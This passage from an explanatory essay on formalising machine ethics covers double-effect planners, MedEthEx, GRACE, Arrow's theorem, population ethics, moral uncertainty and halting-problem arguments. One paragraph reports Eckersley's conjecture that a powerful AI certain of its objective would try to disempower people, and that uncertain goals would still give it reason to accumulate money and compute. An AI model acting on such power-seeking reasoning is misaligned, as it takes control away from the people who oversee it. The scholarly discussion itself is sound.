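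Singh tested the system for eight properties that a Kantian theory should have, such as never producing contradictory obligations. It has all eight, while Moshe Kroy's 1976 attempt has two and the plain logic has none. Singh checked the system against the tests while writing it, which makes this weaker evidence. More surprisingly, Kant's principle leads to a contradiction unless it excludes maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast." Singh found no discussion of this in the philosophical literature, which is the sort of gap that trying to write the program is supposed to expose.

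Singh also applies the system to a famous objection to Kant. A murderer comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is, and Kant's principle seems to forbid lying to him. Korsgaard replies that the murderer is hiding his own intentions, so the real maxim is to lie to a liar, which would still work if everyone adopted it. The system permits the lie, but according to a comment in the proof, the common-sense assumptions taken from Korsgaard's argument aren't used, because they are too weak to produce a prohibition. So the proof doesn't show that her argument makes the lie permissible.

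### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The doctrine of double effect also takes account of purposes, but not of what would happen if everyone did the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it holds that people may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) cites an experiment in which a large number of people judged a series of dilemmas, and their choices followed the doctrine regardless of their ethical views or background.

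*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) turns the doctrine into a check on plans. In its version of the runaway trolley problem, a bystander can pull a lever to divert the trolley from five people to one. The model assigns 5 points if the five live and −5 if they die, 1 point if the one lives and −1 if he dies, and 0 to pulling the lever itself. Pulling it therefore gives a total of 5 − 1 = 4.

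To test whether a harm is a means, the program deletes it from the effects of the plan and runs the plan again. If the purpose is no longer achieved, the harm was a means to it. The five still survive when the one man's death is deleted, so his death is a side effect. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a big man off a footbridge into its path. If the program deletes the effect that leaves him dead on the track, the trolley kills the five, so that harm was a means and the program forbids the push.

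Now suppose that the bystander pulls the same lever because he hates the man on the side track and wants him dead. The movements and the deaths are identical, but the verdict changes:

| Condition | Purpose: the five live | Purpose: the one dies |
|---|---|---|
| No action in the plan is bad in itself | met | met |
| The purpose includes something good | met | not met |
| The purpose includes nothing bad | met | not met |
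| No harm is a means to the purpose | met | not met |
| The final total is above zero | met | met |

A plan has to meet all five conditions, so the program permits the first bystander to pull the lever and forbids the second. Some people will find this hard to accept, since the five die if the second bystander obeys. They may think that he should pull the lever but is a bad man for wanting to, in which case they will want a function that evaluates the act and the motive separately.

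The modeller has to supply every value and every fact, and small choices can reverse the verdict. In the footbridge model, "dead on the track" is a single fact. If the modeller splits it into "on the track", which is neutral, and "dead", which is bad, then deleting the death still leaves a body in the trolley's way, so the death is no longer a means. The program then forbids pushing only because Lindner and colleagues gave pushing a value of −1. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. It is hard to say when a harm is so close to what someone intends that it counts as intended too.

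The condition about the total also works badly as written, because the total covers every fact in the final state, including those the plan didn't affect. Suppose a man dies as a side effect of someone's plan to get an ice cream. If the model also contains five people who were never in danger, their 5 points keep the total positive, and the program can permit the plan. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's condition is better here because it requires the benefits to outweigh the harm by a significant amount.

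For the patient, the verdict depends on the value the modeller gives to forcing a drug on someone. If the value is zero, her distress is just a side effect of saving her life, and the program permits force. If it is negative, the program forbids force, however likely she is to die without the drug. The program can at least report which condition a plan failed. A follow-up, *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020), describes a method that extracts such reasons automatically. For a plan that involves lying, for instance, the method can identify the badness of lying as the necessary and sufficient reason for the verdict.

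### Weighing one duty against another

The doctor has a duty to protect the patient from harm and a duty to respect her choice, and here she can't fully satisfy both. The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought that conflicts like this are normal, and that no single principle covers them all. He described seven prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a stronger duty outweighs it in the case at hand:

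- fidelity: keep promises
- reparation: make up for wrongs you have done
- gratitude: return favours
- justice: treat people as they deserve
- beneficence: do as much good as possible
- nonmaleficence: do as little harm as possible
- self-improvement: develop your own abilities

Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger, beyond using one's intuition. Anderson and colleagues object that people could then do whatever they liked and claim that the stronger duty was on their side. After JEREMY, they built MedEthEx, a program that learns how to weigh duties from cases on which experts agree.

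MedEthEx covers the choice between accepting a competent adult's refusal of treatment and trying again to change her mind. It scores both options on three duties: nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. If the treatment would prevent severe harm, trying again scores +2 for nonmaleficence and accepting scores −2. For milder harm the scores are +1 and −1, and if there is no harm to prevent, both are 0. Beneficence is scored the same way, based on how much the treatment would improve the patient's quality of life. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the patient understands her situation and is deciding freely, and +1 otherwise.

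These values allow 18 different cases. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them, with verdicts based on the views of two published bioethicists and the project's own ethicist:

| Refused treatment | Harm it would prevent | Improvement in life | Fully autonomous? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for a deadly infection, refused for long-held religious reasons | 2 | 2 | yes | accept |
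| Drug for the symptoms of a passing virus, refused because of a false rumour | 0 | 1 | no | accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give a few more months, refused by a man who has convinced himself he has no cancer | 1 | 1 | no | try again |
| Safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, refused out of depression | 0 | 2 | no | try again |

The program cannot reach all these verdicts by giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the weighted scores. In the chemotherapy case, trying again leads by 2 on nonmaleficence and 2 on beneficence, accepting leads by 2 on autonomy, and trying again wins. With fixed weights, doubling all three leads would not change the winner, so leads of 4 on both nonmaleficence and beneficence must outweigh a lead of 4 on autonomy, and therefore also a lead of 3. But in the case of the religious patient, trying again leads by 4 on both nonmaleficence and beneficence, accepting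 leads by only 3 on autonomy, and the right answer is to accept.

MedEthEx instead uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for conditions that cover all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. It learned that a doctor should try again to change a patient's mind if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some preventable harm or give up a large improvement in the patient's life. Otherwise, the doctor should accept the decision.

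Suppose our patient's infection could severely harm her, and she is refusing treatment because her husband has frightened her. Her decision isn't fully autonomous and the harm is preventable, so MedEthEx recommends trying again to persuade her. If she understands the danger and is deciding freely, it recommends accepting her refusal even if she will probably die.

The learned principle gives more weight to preventing harm than to doing good, as Ross did, and Anderson and colleagues find this philosophically interesting. But the four verdicts fit equally well with a principle that treats the two duties alike: if the decision isn't fully autonomous, add the harm score to the improvement score and try again if the sum is at least 2. The two principles give different answers in only one of the 18 cases, in which a patient whose decision isn't fully autonomous refuses something that would prevent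 mild harm without improving her life. MedEthEx's answer is to try again, and the other principle's is to accept her refusal. No expert judged that case for the training set, so the extra weight on harm came from the way the program generalises. Anderson and colleagues plan to refine the principle whenever experts disagree with it about a new case.

People therefore have to supply the list of duties, the scores for each patient and the verdicts to learn from. The program can learn only where experts already agree. It also can't compare either option with forced treatment, because its designers left that out of the dilemma.

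A different response to the Andersons is to eliminate conflicts between duties. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a properly programmed machine may eventually have only one duty, to satisfice expected welfare, meaning to bring about enough of it rather than the most possible. Someone would still have to decide how much is enough, and a patient's refusal might again count for little if it lowered expected welfare.

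### Rules that give way

A programmer can also rank rules directly. The philosopher John Horty treats reasons as default rules, each of which supports a conclusion unless a higher-ranked rule defeats it. A defeated rule still applies in other cases. The standard logic of obligation, by contrast, becomes inconsistent if two strict rules require incompatible acts.

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a simulated robot that learns such rules. The robot delivers packages across a narrow bridge, and people sometimes fall off it into dangerous water. At first the robot may ignore a drowning person, because it has no rule about rescue. A moral judge then tells it that it had a reason to help, and it adds the rule. The judge can also teach the robot which rule takes priority when it can reach a drowning person only by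 pushing someone else off the bridge. Dargasz discusses one weakness of this approach, which is that a ranking doesn't account for probabilities. If rescue ranks higher, the robot will push someone in even when the rescue is unlikely to succeed.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into a design for controlling almost any AI system. GRACE has three parts. A moral module uses ranked default rules to determine which types of action are permissible, a decision-making module chooses the most useful action of those types, and a guard blocks any action outside them.

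Their example is an imaginary therapy assistant that starts with two rules. It must protect private information and follow a patient's explicit wishes, and wishes take priority over privacy. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. Because his location is private and he hasn't expressed a wish, the assistant protects the information and does nothing. A human moral advisor objects that it should have reported the danger, so the moral module adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above privacy.

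This is easy to inspect and correct, which is an advantage over a program whose rules nobody can read. But in the example, the assistant has to fail a patient before anyone corrects it. The correction also ranks every foreseeable harm above every piece of private information, so the assistant might report a patient who plans to go running on an injured knee. The advisor would then have to add a rule about minor injuries, and particularists would expect the exceptions never to end.

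In the next scenario the patient writes the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. As before, the rule about harm overrides the rule about privacy. But the patient's wish conflicts with the duty to report, and nobody has ranked the two. The moral module therefore permits both actions, and the decision-making module chooses between them based on its estimate of the risk and its goal of providing effective therapy. So the decision-making module, which GRACE was designed to keep separate from moral reasoning, makes the hardest moral choice in the example.

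The advisor could rank one of the rules above the other, but then the assistant would treat every such patient alike, whether he was confused or had thought about his decision for years. To distinguish these cases, the advisor would have to write narrower rules about what makes a wish the patient's own. In MedEthEx, whoever enters the autonomy score has to make the same judgement.

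## When several values give no single ranking

GRACE permits both actions when nobody has ranked the rules that conflict. A hospital might try to avoid such gaps by ranking the options under each of its values and going with the majority. Suppose it cares about the patient's survival, her trust in the staff, and how much staff time each option takes. A quick injection takes less time than an hour of persuasion, so the rankings might look like this:

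| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | force | persuade | accept |
| Trust | persuade | accept | force |
| Staff time | accept | force | persuade |

Force beats persuasion by two to one, on survival and staff time. Persuasion beats acceptance by two to one, on survival and trust. But acceptance beats force by two to one, on trust and staff time. Every option loses to another, so there is no best one.

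If the staff compare two options first and then compare the winner with the third, the third option always wins, so the order determines the result. For example, if they start with force and persuasion, they end up choosing acceptance.

The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this cycle among voters in 1785. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) explains that it can also arise when researchers rank AI models by several metrics. One remedy is to restrict which combinations of rankings may occur. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1966 that an odd number of rankings without ties never produces a majority cycle if every set of three options includes one that is never ranked last among the three, never ranked first or never ranked second. If restraining the patient took four nurses, the ranking by staff time would be accept, persuade, force. Persuasion would then never come last, and the majority would rank persuasion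 first, acceptance second and force third. But a hospital can't count on the facts of a case to meet Sen's condition.

### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps some other method of combining rankings would do better. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved, while still a graduate student, that with more than two options no method meets all of five modest conditions. He was writing about voters, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes how others have applied his framework to several criteria or values. The conditions then become:

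- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result always ranks the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and is never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if one option is above another for every value, it is above it in the result.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the result for any two options depends only on how those two compare for each value.
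- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single value whose strict preferences the result always follows.

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that the theorem doesn't apply to moral values because their rankings, unlike voters', can't change once the facts are fixed. There is only one way to rank the three options by survival, so the method doesn't need to handle every combination of rankings. That is true for one patient, but a hospital would use its function on thousands, and the rankings could differ between them. For a frail patient, being held down might be more dangerous than the infection. A function that received only rankings of "force", "persuade" and "accept" would therefore have to handle many combinations. Arrow's options are normally read as fixed, not as categories applied to different patients, but the mathematics is the same. Hurley's argument also doesn't remove the cycle above,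 which can arise with a single patient.

Dropping non-dictatorship is easy. The planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) can rank moral theories by priority. In one example, the best policy is to steal insulin under utilitarianism but to wait under an absolutist theory. The planner follows the theory with higher priority, and needs another method if the two rank equally. If the hospital gave survival priority, it would force the drug on the patient for the slightest gain in her chances of survival, however much trust that destroyed.

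Dropping independence allows the Borda count, which gives points for each position. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, all three options score 6. If a fourth option is added, transferring the patient to another hospital, first place earns four points. The original three still tie, on 9, if transfer comes last on every value. If transfer instead comes third on trust, ahead of force, and second on staff time, acceptance scores 9, persuasion 8 and force 7. Transfer's position has made acceptance the winner, even though transfer is worse than acceptance on every value and the order of the original three is unchanged on each.

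The ordering condition can also be weakened so that only strict preferences must be consistent. A can then tie with B, and B with C, without A tying with C. Allan Gibbard proved that this produces an "oligarchy" if the other conditions stay in place. The combined ranking puts one option above another whenever every value in a certain group does, and never does so when any value in that group ranks the two the other way. If the group contains all three of the hospital's values, the three options tie. Giving up weak Pareto is even less attractive, and it wouldn't settle the patient's case, where no pair of options is ranked the same way by all three values.

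### Using strengths of preference

The best escape is to use more information than bare rankings contain. The order "force, persuade, accept" doesn't reveal whether force improves the patient's chances by a lot or a little. Here are some invented scores out of 100 that fit the three rankings:

| | Survival | Trust | Staff time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 98 | 10 | 85 | 193 |
| Persuade | 90 | 90 | 80 | 260 |
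| Accept | 80 | 80 | 90 | 250 |

Persuasion wins, and there is no cycle because the totals are ordinary numbers. But if a point of staff time counted three times as much, acceptance would beat persuasion by 430 to 420. Sen proved that strengths of preference avoid the impossibility only if they are comparable, so that a gain for one voter, or on one value, can make up for a loss on another. Arrow had left strengths out because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. For a hospital, comparing values is like weighing duties within a single theory, and someone has to supply the weights.

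Grades require less precision. Suppose force is excellent for survival, terrible for trust and acceptable for staff time. Persuasion is good, good and poor on the same three values, and acceptance is acceptable, acceptable and good. The middle grade is "good" for persuasion and "acceptable" for the other two, so persuasion ranks first. Ranking by the middle grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, reworded for grades, when the number of judges (here, the values) is odd and at least three. It still requires "good" to mean the same thing for staff time as for survival. If each value had its own grading standard, a result closely related to Arrow's would apply.

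Halpern and Micha (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, treat training AI on different people's judgements as the same kind of problem. They describe how to use conditions like Arrow's to identify where a method of combining those judgements must fail.

### Adding people

Comparable numbers solve the problem at the bedside, but they don't solve every problem of this sort. Some choices, such as whether to fund fertility treatment, affect how many people will ever live. Values can then conflict even if everyone's welfare is a known number on a common scale. The best-known example is an argument that Derek Parfit published in 1984. Here is a version with three possible worlds, where a life with welfare above zero is worth living:

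| World | Who lives there |
|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 |
| A+ | the same 1,000 people at 100, and 999,000 others at 1 |
| Z | 1,000,000 people at 2 |

1. A+ is not worse than A. The original thousand are as happy as before, and the others have lives worth living, which harm nobody.
2. Z is better than A+. It has the same number of people, its total welfare is 2,000,000 instead of 1,099,000, and everyone is equally well off.
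3. So Z is better than A.

Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion because everyone in Z has a life barely worth living. The same steps work however happy the people in A are, as long as A+ contains enough additional people. Anyone who accepts steps 1 and 2 but still ranks A above Z has another cyclic ranking.

The argument has a gap at step 3, which follows only if A+ is at least as good as A. "Not worse" guarantees this only if any two worlds can be ranked. If A and A+ are incomparable, A+ is not worse than A, but a world better than A+ need not be better than A. A philosopher can also accept the Repugnant Conclusion, as Michael Huemer and others have.

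The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, makes both replies less comfortable. His theorem allows some populations to be incomparable. It also doesn't assume that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. It states that no ranking of populations, complete or not, meets these five conditions:

- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.
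- **General non-extreme priority:** there is some number of people such that giving them excellent lives instead of barely good ones makes up for a slight loss to one other person.
- **Non-elitism:** a slight loss to one better-off person can be made up for by raising enough worse-off people to her new level.
- **Weak non-sadism:** there is some number of lives of suffering such that adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding them.
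- **Weak quality addition:** for any existing population, there is some number of excellent lives, and some number of terrible ones, such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones along with any number of barely good lives.

The last condition rules out what Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare, implies this conclusion. A world of a thousand people with welfare 100 has a total of 100,000. A world with a thousand people suffering at −100 and 200,001 people at 1 has a total of 100,001, so total utilitarianism ranks it higher.

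The proof assumes that only finitely many slight steps separate any two levels of welfare. If that is false, a theory on which enough excellent lives are better than any number of barely good ones may satisfy all five conditions. Its defenders then have to say where welfare drops sharply in a long series of lives, each with slightly more pain than the last.

### An argument against exact value functions

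In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued from such results that a machine with power over people's lives should not have a single exact value function. He relied mainly on an earlier theorem from Arrhenius's *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000). Any value function that ranks every outcome must violate at least one of the principles in these theorems. Eckersley thought this already mattered in practice, because a program that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests makes trade-offs between people's length of life, quality of life and fertility, whether or not its designers notice.

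Eckersley considered the reply that a machine could learn its value function from people instead. If it learns a complete ranking, the theorem applies to that ranking too, and the people who train it will have the conflicting intuitions themselves. Another reply is to reject one of the principles, but he thought that would be irresponsible while there is so little agreement about which one should go. He recommended building uncertainty into the objective, so that the machine's ranking of two outcomes is sometimes uncertain.

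Eckersley's proposal doesn't satisfy the principles either. If a principle requires one outcome to be at least as good as another, a machine that leaves their ranking uncertain fails to meet it. Arrhenius's 2011 theorem also covers incomplete rankings. Under the proposal, the machine is uncertain about several principles instead of confidently violating one, which may be safer if it can stop and ask someone.

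Eckersley also conjectured that a powerful machine certain of an open-ended objective would almost always try to disempower people, because they might interfere. He thought a machine with uncertain objectives would do so only if people threatened many of those objectives at once. He didn't prove either conjecture. The second is more doubtful, since a machine unsure which of two goals is right still has a reason to gather money and computers that would serve both.

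In *What if Ethics is Provably Self-Contradictory?*, Yitz, a user of the forum LessWrong, drew a more radical possibility from Arrhenius's work, that no consistent formal system could capture human ethics. One reader answered that utilitarianism is only an approximation, because reducing the many dimensions of happiness to one number works in ordinary cases but fails in extreme ones. Yitz agreed that this might be fine for people, but wondered what would follow for a superintelligent machine if even a very detailed model of ethics contained contradictions. Another reader suggested a rule of avoiding extreme situations, or at least approaching them slowly enough to see how people feel about them.

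The second suggestion is sensible for a hospital, which will never have to choose between A and Z. Arrhenius's theorem shows that five claims can't all be true, so anyone who believes all five is mistaken about at least one. It doesn't show that ethics contradicts itself. A consistent function is easy to write, since a program that adds up welfare is consistent, but every consistent function gives some verdicts that most people find very hard to believe.

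### Answering "neither"

A partial ranking leaves some pairs of options unranked, which is different from ranking them as equally good. If acceptance and persuasion were tied, shortening the conversation by five minutes would make persuasion better. If they are incomparable, they may remain so after a small improvement to one.

The simplest partial ranking puts one option above another only if it ranks higher on every value. In the patient example with four options, this leaves force, persuasion and acceptance unranked among themselves, but puts acceptance above transferring her to another hospital. So a partial ranking can rule out some bad options even when it can't select the best.

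A function can't remove a cycle by answering "neither" for only one pair. Suppose the hospital still judges force better than persuasion and persuasion better than acceptance, but answers "neither" for acceptance and force. The first two judgements imply that force is better than acceptance, which contradicts the "neither". Eckersley proved that at least two of the judgements in any such cycle must become uncertain.

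He proved a similar result for probabilities. Any consistent ranking of the three options contradicts at least one of the judgements "force over persuasion", "persuasion over acceptance" and "acceptance over force". Their probabilities of being wrong therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be ⅓ or more. In a cycle of *k* judgements, at least one has a probability of 1/*k* or more of being wrong. Longer cycles require less doubt about each judgement, so when a theorem has many weak premises, there may be none that looks especially suspicious.

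Someone still has to act when the function returns "neither". Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, choosing at random, looking for a better option and asking a human supervisor. At the bedside, doing nothing means accepting the patient's refusal, so stopping at "neither" in effect selects one of the options the function couldn't rank. Asking the supervisor is better if there is time, but the supervisor may not be able to rank the options either.

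### Weighing theories by their probability

Instead of leaving a gap, the hospital could treat its doubts about ethics like its doubts about medicine. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend giving each moral theory a credence, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Each theory also gives each option a level of choiceworthiness, which represents the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The expected choiceworthiness of an option *a* is

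EC(*a*) = C(T₁) × CW₁(*a*) + C(T₂) × CW₂(*a*) + …

where C(T₁) is the credence in the first theory and CW₁(*a*) is the choiceworthiness of *a* according to it. The function selects the option with the highest total. Suppose a nurse is evenly divided between a theory based on welfare and one based on respect for people's choices:

| | Welfare theory (0.5) | Respect theory (0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
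|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Persuade | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Accept | −20 | 0 | −10 |

Persuasion is slightly wrong according to both theories, but it is the best choice for someone who doesn't know which is true, because it avoids the risk of doing something terrible. MacAskill and colleagues use an example with this structure to argue against always following one's favourite theory. That policy also depends on how one counts theories. A person might have 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Her favourite theory would be utilitarianism, even though she is 98% sure it is false.

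They also argue that moral and factual doubts are hard to keep apart. Sophie is sure that she shouldn't eat a person, but unsure whether a chicken is a person. She doesn't know if her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person in the moral sense. It would be bizarre if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

The formula assumes that the theories' numbers are on the same scale. Multiplying all of the respect theory's numbers by 100 would not change that theory's advice, but it would change the overall scores to −1,000 for force, −101 for persuasion and −10 for acceptance. The nurse would then switch to acceptance because of a change of units. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) raises this problem for machines and expresses doubt that any scale could make theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology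 comparable.

MacAskill and colleagues think comparisons between theories are often meaningful. They rescale theories that have meaningful numbers but no common scale so that each theory's scores have the same variance, a measure of how far scores spread around their average. This rescaling would undo the multiplication by 100. If a theory only ranks options, they use the Borda count.

This is practical, but it still requires choosing which options to measure the spread over. If the nurse uses only the three at the bedside, a theory on which the decision hardly matters gets as much influence as one on which it matters enormously. If she uses every option anyone could ever face, someone has to list them all. MacAskill and colleagues also accept that their full account can be intransitive across different sets of options, so it doesn't completely eliminate cycles like Condorcet's.

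Even a common scale can let an improbable theory take over. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, imagine a firefighting robot that has time to protect only one of two rooms. It can see one person lying in the right-hand room. There is a 50% chance that four people are behind the closed door on the left. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory that scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. It has a credence of 0.01 in a theory with a near-absolute duty to rescue the visible person, which scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The totals are:

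- left room: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99
- right room: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

The robot goes right because of a theory it considers 99% likely to be false. Szabo and colleagues propose discarding the most extreme scores before averaging, or using the median score weighted by credence, which would send the robot left. But with only two theories, the weighted median is always the more probable theory's score. If the credences were 51% and 49%, the robot would ignore the second theory however much was at stake, which MacAskill and colleagues wanted to avoid.

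Both problems arise together in population ethics. Suppose a health ministry has 99% credence that the best world is the one with the highest average welfare, and 1% that it is the one with the highest total. Weighting the raw averages and totals by credence gives world A a score of 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,099, while Z scores about 20,002. A 1% credence in total utilitarianism is therefore enough to produce the Repugnant Conclusion. A different exchange rate between averages and totals could put A ahead, but at any fixed rate, a large enough Z will win. The weighted median would rank A above Z because it follows the average view. But on the average view, adding one person in agony, at −100, to world A is better than adding a thousand very happy people at 90, because the first lowers the average to 99.8 and the second lowers it to 95.

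## Whether some ethical questions are undecidable

A health ministry that adopts the average view will always get a verdict, even if it strongly dislikes some of the verdicts. Several writers have argued that other ethical questions are harder, because no algorithm can answer all of them correctly, even with unlimited time. Their arguments rely on the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in the 1930s.

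### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero will stop, but one that starts at 1 and keeps adding 1 until it reaches a negative number never will. The halting problem is to work out, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop.

Suppose someone had written a checker that could always tell whether a program would halt on a given input. They could use it to write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program as its input. Contrary uses the checker to determine whether that program would halt on its own text. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is no, Contrary halts. Now suppose Contrary is run on its own text. If the checker's answer is that Contrary will halt, Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is that it will run forever, Contrary halts. The checker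 is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

Half of the halting problem is still easy, because anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. But if the program hasn't halted after a year, it might halt later or run forever.

### The engineer and the railway switch

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, turn this into a moral problem. They begin with an ordinary trolley dilemma, in which neither choice is entirely right, and move on to cases where one choice is right but the agent can't tell which. In one of these, a bystander sees a villainess pulling a lever to send a trolley towards workers, and can stop her only by shooting her. The switch has rusted solid, so the shot would injure her for nothing, but the bystander doesn't know this. A person or a robot could make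 this mistake. In the final case, the agent has all the information.

The railway is replacing the rusty switch with an automatic one, and the engineer who wrote its control program turns out to be the villainess, who seems to have repented. She hands over the complete source code. The program might still send a train towards workers on a closed track on a certain date or after a certain sequence of signals, just as the Michelangelo virus did its damage only on one day of the year. A robot has to inspect the code, which determines the one right choice. If the program is safe on every possible input, the robot must release the engineer and let her install it. Otherwise, the robot must keep her in custody.

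No algorithm makes the right choice every time, even if the engineer truthfully promises that her program always responds quickly. The promise seems to help, since it rules out endless loops. But she can take any program B, with any input y, and build it into a controller that works like this:

1. Count the symbols in the incoming sequence of signals, and call this number n.
2. Run B on y for n steps.
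3. If B has halted by then, send the train towards the workers. Otherwise, set the switch correctly.

The controller always finishes in time roughly proportional to n, but it is dangerous on some input if and only if B eventually halts. For example, if B halts after a million steps, any sequence of a million signals will send the train at the workers. A robot that could tell whether each such controller is safe could therefore solve the halting problem.

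For example, suppose the engineer had arrived in 1990 with a program B that searches for positive whole numbers satisfying aᵏ + bᵏ = cᵏ, with k greater than 2, and halts if it finds any. By Fermat's Last Theorem, there are none, so her controller would have been safe and she would have deserved to go free. But no guard could have shown this until 1994, when Andrew Wiles proved the theorem after mathematicians had been trying for over 350 years.

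The robot can eventually identify a guilty engineer by testing one input after another until it finds one that makes the malicious program misbehave. But if the program is safe, the tests will never end and the engineer will stay in custody for life. Any robot that always reaches a decision will sometimes free a guilty engineer or condemn an innocent one. Englert and colleagues also imagine armed drones that land on suspicious lorries, inspect their autopilot software, and use deadly force if and only if terrorists have tampered with it. Those drones would face the same problem.

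### A hard fact and an easy rule

The ethical part of the engineer's case is simple. She should be released if the program is safe and detained if it isn't. If the description of the case says "the program is safe on every input", a function needs only one check to return the right verdict. The undecidable part is whether that statement is true. A payroll program would have the same problem if the engineer's bonus depended on the safety of her code.

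The case is also artificial because it ties her freedom to the software. A real railway could send her home and refuse to install the program. Englert and colleagues also count the robot's choice as moral only if it fits what the code would actually do. If Stenseke is right that a moral theory shouldn't give people problems they can't solve, the robot's duty is only to act reasonably on what it can find out.

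The question about any single engineer is also decidable because, as with Caesar's breakfast, one of two trivial programs prints the correct answer. Only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable, and this family is undecidable only if signal sequences can be of unlimited length. If a switch receives one signal per second and the railway scraps it after 30 years, it will receive fewer than a billion signals. Anyone who recognised how the controller worked could check whether B halted within a billion steps, which might take a computer a few seconds. If the engineer had disguised the controller's structure, the robot might have to test every possible sequence of signals. That would take far too long, but the obstacle would be limited computing resources, as in the problems that Stenseke studies.

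Englert and colleagues accept that such cases may be rare. They add that "rare" is hard to define here, because there are infinitely many programs and the proportion with a given property can depend on how one encodes them.

### Machines that might never decide

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, draws a much broader conclusion from the halting problem. The argument goes roughly like this:

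1. A machine that reasons about ethics turns a moral problem into a yes-or-no question and runs an algorithm to answer it.
2. No algorithm can tell in advance, for every machine and every question, whether the machine will reach an answer.
3. So a machine may keep computing forever without making a moral decision.
4. A moral agent must be able to decide, as a human operator always does.
5. So the machine is not a moral agent.

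Passamonti's example is a military drone that might never choose between its possible actions. The argument applies only to machines that learn their moral principles from the bottom up, and Passamonti accepts that some moral decisions are computable.

Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. The halting problem rules out a single checker that can tell whether any given program will halt, but many programs always halt, and this can be easy to prove. Passamonti writes that Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". This is false of a program that adds two numbers, since another program can easily predict that it will stop and what it will print.

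A programmer can also limit the drone's deliberation to, say, five seconds, after which it takes the best option it has found, or flies home if it has found none. Restricting the argument to machines that learn doesn't help it either. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that the most common neural networks do a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input, so they always halt.

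The human operator in step 4 always decides because tiredness, orders or events eventually cut the deliberation short. A timer does the same for the drone. Neither kind of cutoff guarantees the right decision. Kanwal and colleagues cite research in which time pressure impaired people's deeper moral reasoning but left their surface judgements intact.

Reaching a decision in time may even be part of being moral. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, imagines a driverless bus carrying twenty schoolchildren. It has less than a second to choose between hitting a cyclist, hitting a car full of elderly people, and driving off a 400-metre bluff. If it deliberates too long, it goes over the edge. Fox argues that a machine that hesitated like this in almost every emergency could not count as moral, however good its eventual conclusions.

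A function that stops at a deadline will sometimes depart from the theory it is meant to follow. In *Ethics in Computing*, a bachelor's thesis in mathematics and philosophy, Hale (2019) argues that this needn't matter much in practice, because computable procedures can give largely the same verdicts as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, although a perfect match is impossible.

Hale identifies Arrow's theorem as one obstacle. Another is that an action may have no expected value. Suppose its benefits follow a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but makes extreme outcomes much more common. The average of a million outcomes is then just as erratic as a single outcome, so a utilitarian program has no long-run average to calculate. A person applying the theory by hand would have the same problem. The programmer could limit how good or bad an outcome can be, but the verdict might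 then depend on the limit chosen.

### Doing the opposite of the verdict

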